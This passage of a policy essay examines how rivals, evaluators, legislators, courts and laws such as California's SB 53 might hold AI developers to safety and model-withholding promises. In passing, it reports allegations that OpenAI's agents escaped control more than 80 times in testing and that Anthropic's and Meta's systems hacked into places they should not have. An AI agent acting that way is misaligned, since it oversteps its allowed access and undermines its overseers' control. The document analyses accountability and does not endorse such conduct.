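An opposition party exposes the government's failures because it wants to replace the government. Critics of an AI developer such as OpenAI cannot take over the company by proving that it broke a promise, so they need some other incentive.

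| Critic | What it knows | What it gains by exposing a breach | What it can do to the managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition party | Much of what the government knows | Votes, and perhaps office | Replace them at an election |
| Staff | Often a great deal about their own projects | Little, and they may lose jobs and shares | Resign, or threaten to resign together |
| Rival developers | Their own tests, and some industry gossip | Customers and public trust | Compete with them or sue them |
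| Outside evaluators | What their agreement lets them see | A reputation for honesty | Publish findings or withdraw |
| Critical legislators | What the company tells them, unless they can compel more | Publicity and votes | Question them and propose laws |

Rivals have the strongest commercial motive, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, has acted on it in court. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* says one of his claims concerned OpenAI's retreat from publishing details of how it trained its models. This resembles a complaint about a broken release commitment, and a rival can make it without inside help because anyone can see that the details are missing. A lawsuit can also make internal records public, and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition said the spring 2026 trial had revealed new evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

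A rival is less likely to expose a breach of a withholding commitment, because it would need to know what was happening inside the other company and may have similar problems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. A rival that learns of a breach may prefer to copy it, using the early release as an excuse to release its own model.

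Evaluators have access, but they have a weaker motive than an opposition party to expose a breach. Reporting a serious breach could greatly improve METR's reputation, but it could also end METR's access to the company. An opposition party keeps its seats in the legislature even when it annoys the government.

Legislators do seek office, and they can win votes by attacking an unpopular company. But a legislator acting alone can embarrass a company without being able to make it open its records. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release logs from its July security incidents. His office called OpenAI's answer "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

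### Law in place of voters

Courts and regulators can demand records and impose penalties, so they might fill the roles of both the opposition and the voters. The California Attorney General tested part of this idea on 16 November 2026 by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models and of failing to follow its internal policies. It says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts that safety assurances can amount to unfair or fraudulent business practices, the same reasoning could apply to a company that falsely says it is withholding a model.

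No court has ruled on these allegations. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem every major developer has found. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint also shows how hard it can be for a state to obtain evidence. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, an evaluator working inside the company may see more than an attorney general does. A court could order OpenAI to produce more, but this may take months, and a model may be withheld for only a few weeks.

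The possible penalty is very uncertain. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted once against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. California courts have also counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. On that basis, a million users would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

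Politicians who enforce the law have mixed motives too. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI investment helped California turn a multi-billion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. State bank examiners seem to have been lenient partly because they worried about their local economies, and a state that depends on AI companies could be lenient for the same reason. California sued anyway, which is some evidence that it will accept the risk.

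In a suit over ChatGPT's effects on users, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, falsely assured people that the product was safe, and asks the court to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability is closer to losing an election than a company fine is, because shareholders cannot bear the whole penalty for the leader.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry into AI developers. The commission has long treated a broken privacy policy as a deceptive practice. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order about its privacy promises. The precedent is encouraging because companies chose most of what their privacy policies said, as AI developers do with safety frameworks. But Facebook paid for violating an order that followed earlier deception, so a company's first broken promise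 may cost it much less.

Senate Bill 53 applies more directly. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids them from making materially false statements about whether they have done so. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most about 18 hours' revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue.

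| Law | Can it punish a secret breach of a withholding promise? | Can it punish an announced change of policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception law, as the FTC and the states enforce it | Yes, if the company's statements misled people | Rarely |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, most clearly if the promise is in the legally required framework | No, if the company publishes the new text and its reasons |
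| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California, with up to $3 million for repeat violations | Much as in California |
| Audit duties in Illinois's legislation on AI developers | An audit could uncover one | No |
| California's planned registry of AI auditors | No, it concerns the auditors | No |
| EU AI Act | Mostly not while the model stays inside the company | Only if the later release breaks the Act's own rules |

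These laws mainly address the information problem. They can penalize a developer for falsely claiming that a model is locked away, but they do not stop it from announcing that it has changed its mind. Anthropic probably would not have broken any of them by openly replacing its pause pledge. An audit duty has an advantage over a registry because it requires the developer to have an auditor, while a registry only helps people find one.

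Governments can also keep a model off the market even when the developer has promised nothing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had to postpone its full launch and offer the model in tiers with limited access. Such intervention is far more powerful than an audience cost, but it depends on what officials want. It also makes companies' motives harder to read, since a developer could attribute a delay the government demanded to its own caution.

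### When liability makes silence safer

Heavy penalties for broken promises might lead careful companies to promise less, since a developer that makes no promise cannot be punished for breaking one. Suppose a promise earns goodwill worth 30 to a developer that means to keep it, and breaking it later would bring 400. If courts punish half of real breaches and wrongly punish 5 per cent of developers that comply, the penalty must be about 890 to deter a breach. But once the penalty exceeds 600, the expected loss from wrongful punishment is more than 30, so the developer makes no promise.

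If better evidence from a verifier halves the share of wrongful penalties, the developer will accept a penalty of up to 1,200, and about 840 is enough to hold it to its commitment. Accurate verification therefore makes strict liability easier for honest developers to accept.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, but the framework can be modest. Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for the law and a separate voluntary scaling policy, and the critic Nathan Calvin considers the compliance framework weaker. A company that wanted to limit its legal risk would put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, though one company's drafting doesn't prove that liability caused the difference.

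The whistleblower rules in SB 53 have a related gap. They protect staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR that the company has ignored its framework may not be protected.

### How much elections really do

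Defenders of the comparison can reply that elections don't discipline leaders very well either. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, often years after a broken promise, and a president in his last term will not face them again. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often follow party loyalty and punish leaders for events outside their control. The search through real crises found hardly any leaders who suffered for making empty threats. If voters seldom punish broken promises, it matters less that a company doesn't face voters.

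Weeks' results strengthen this reply. If most autocracies can make threats as believable as those of democracies, voters cannot be essential to credibility. Credibility depends on whether some organised group can remove the leader and whether outsiders can see that it might. A developer with an independent board, a dated commitment and a verifier who reports to that board might be more believable than an elected government with inattentive voters.

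The reply works less well for the information that critics provide. In a democracy, the law protects an opposition party's right to speak and to stand for office, whatever the government thinks of it. An AI researcher who talks to an outside evaluator has much weaker protection, and the evaluator needs the company's permission to enter the building. A developer could reduce this difference with a contract that allows staff to speak to its verifier without telling their managers, and lets the verifier examine the evidence if the company later dismisses any of them.
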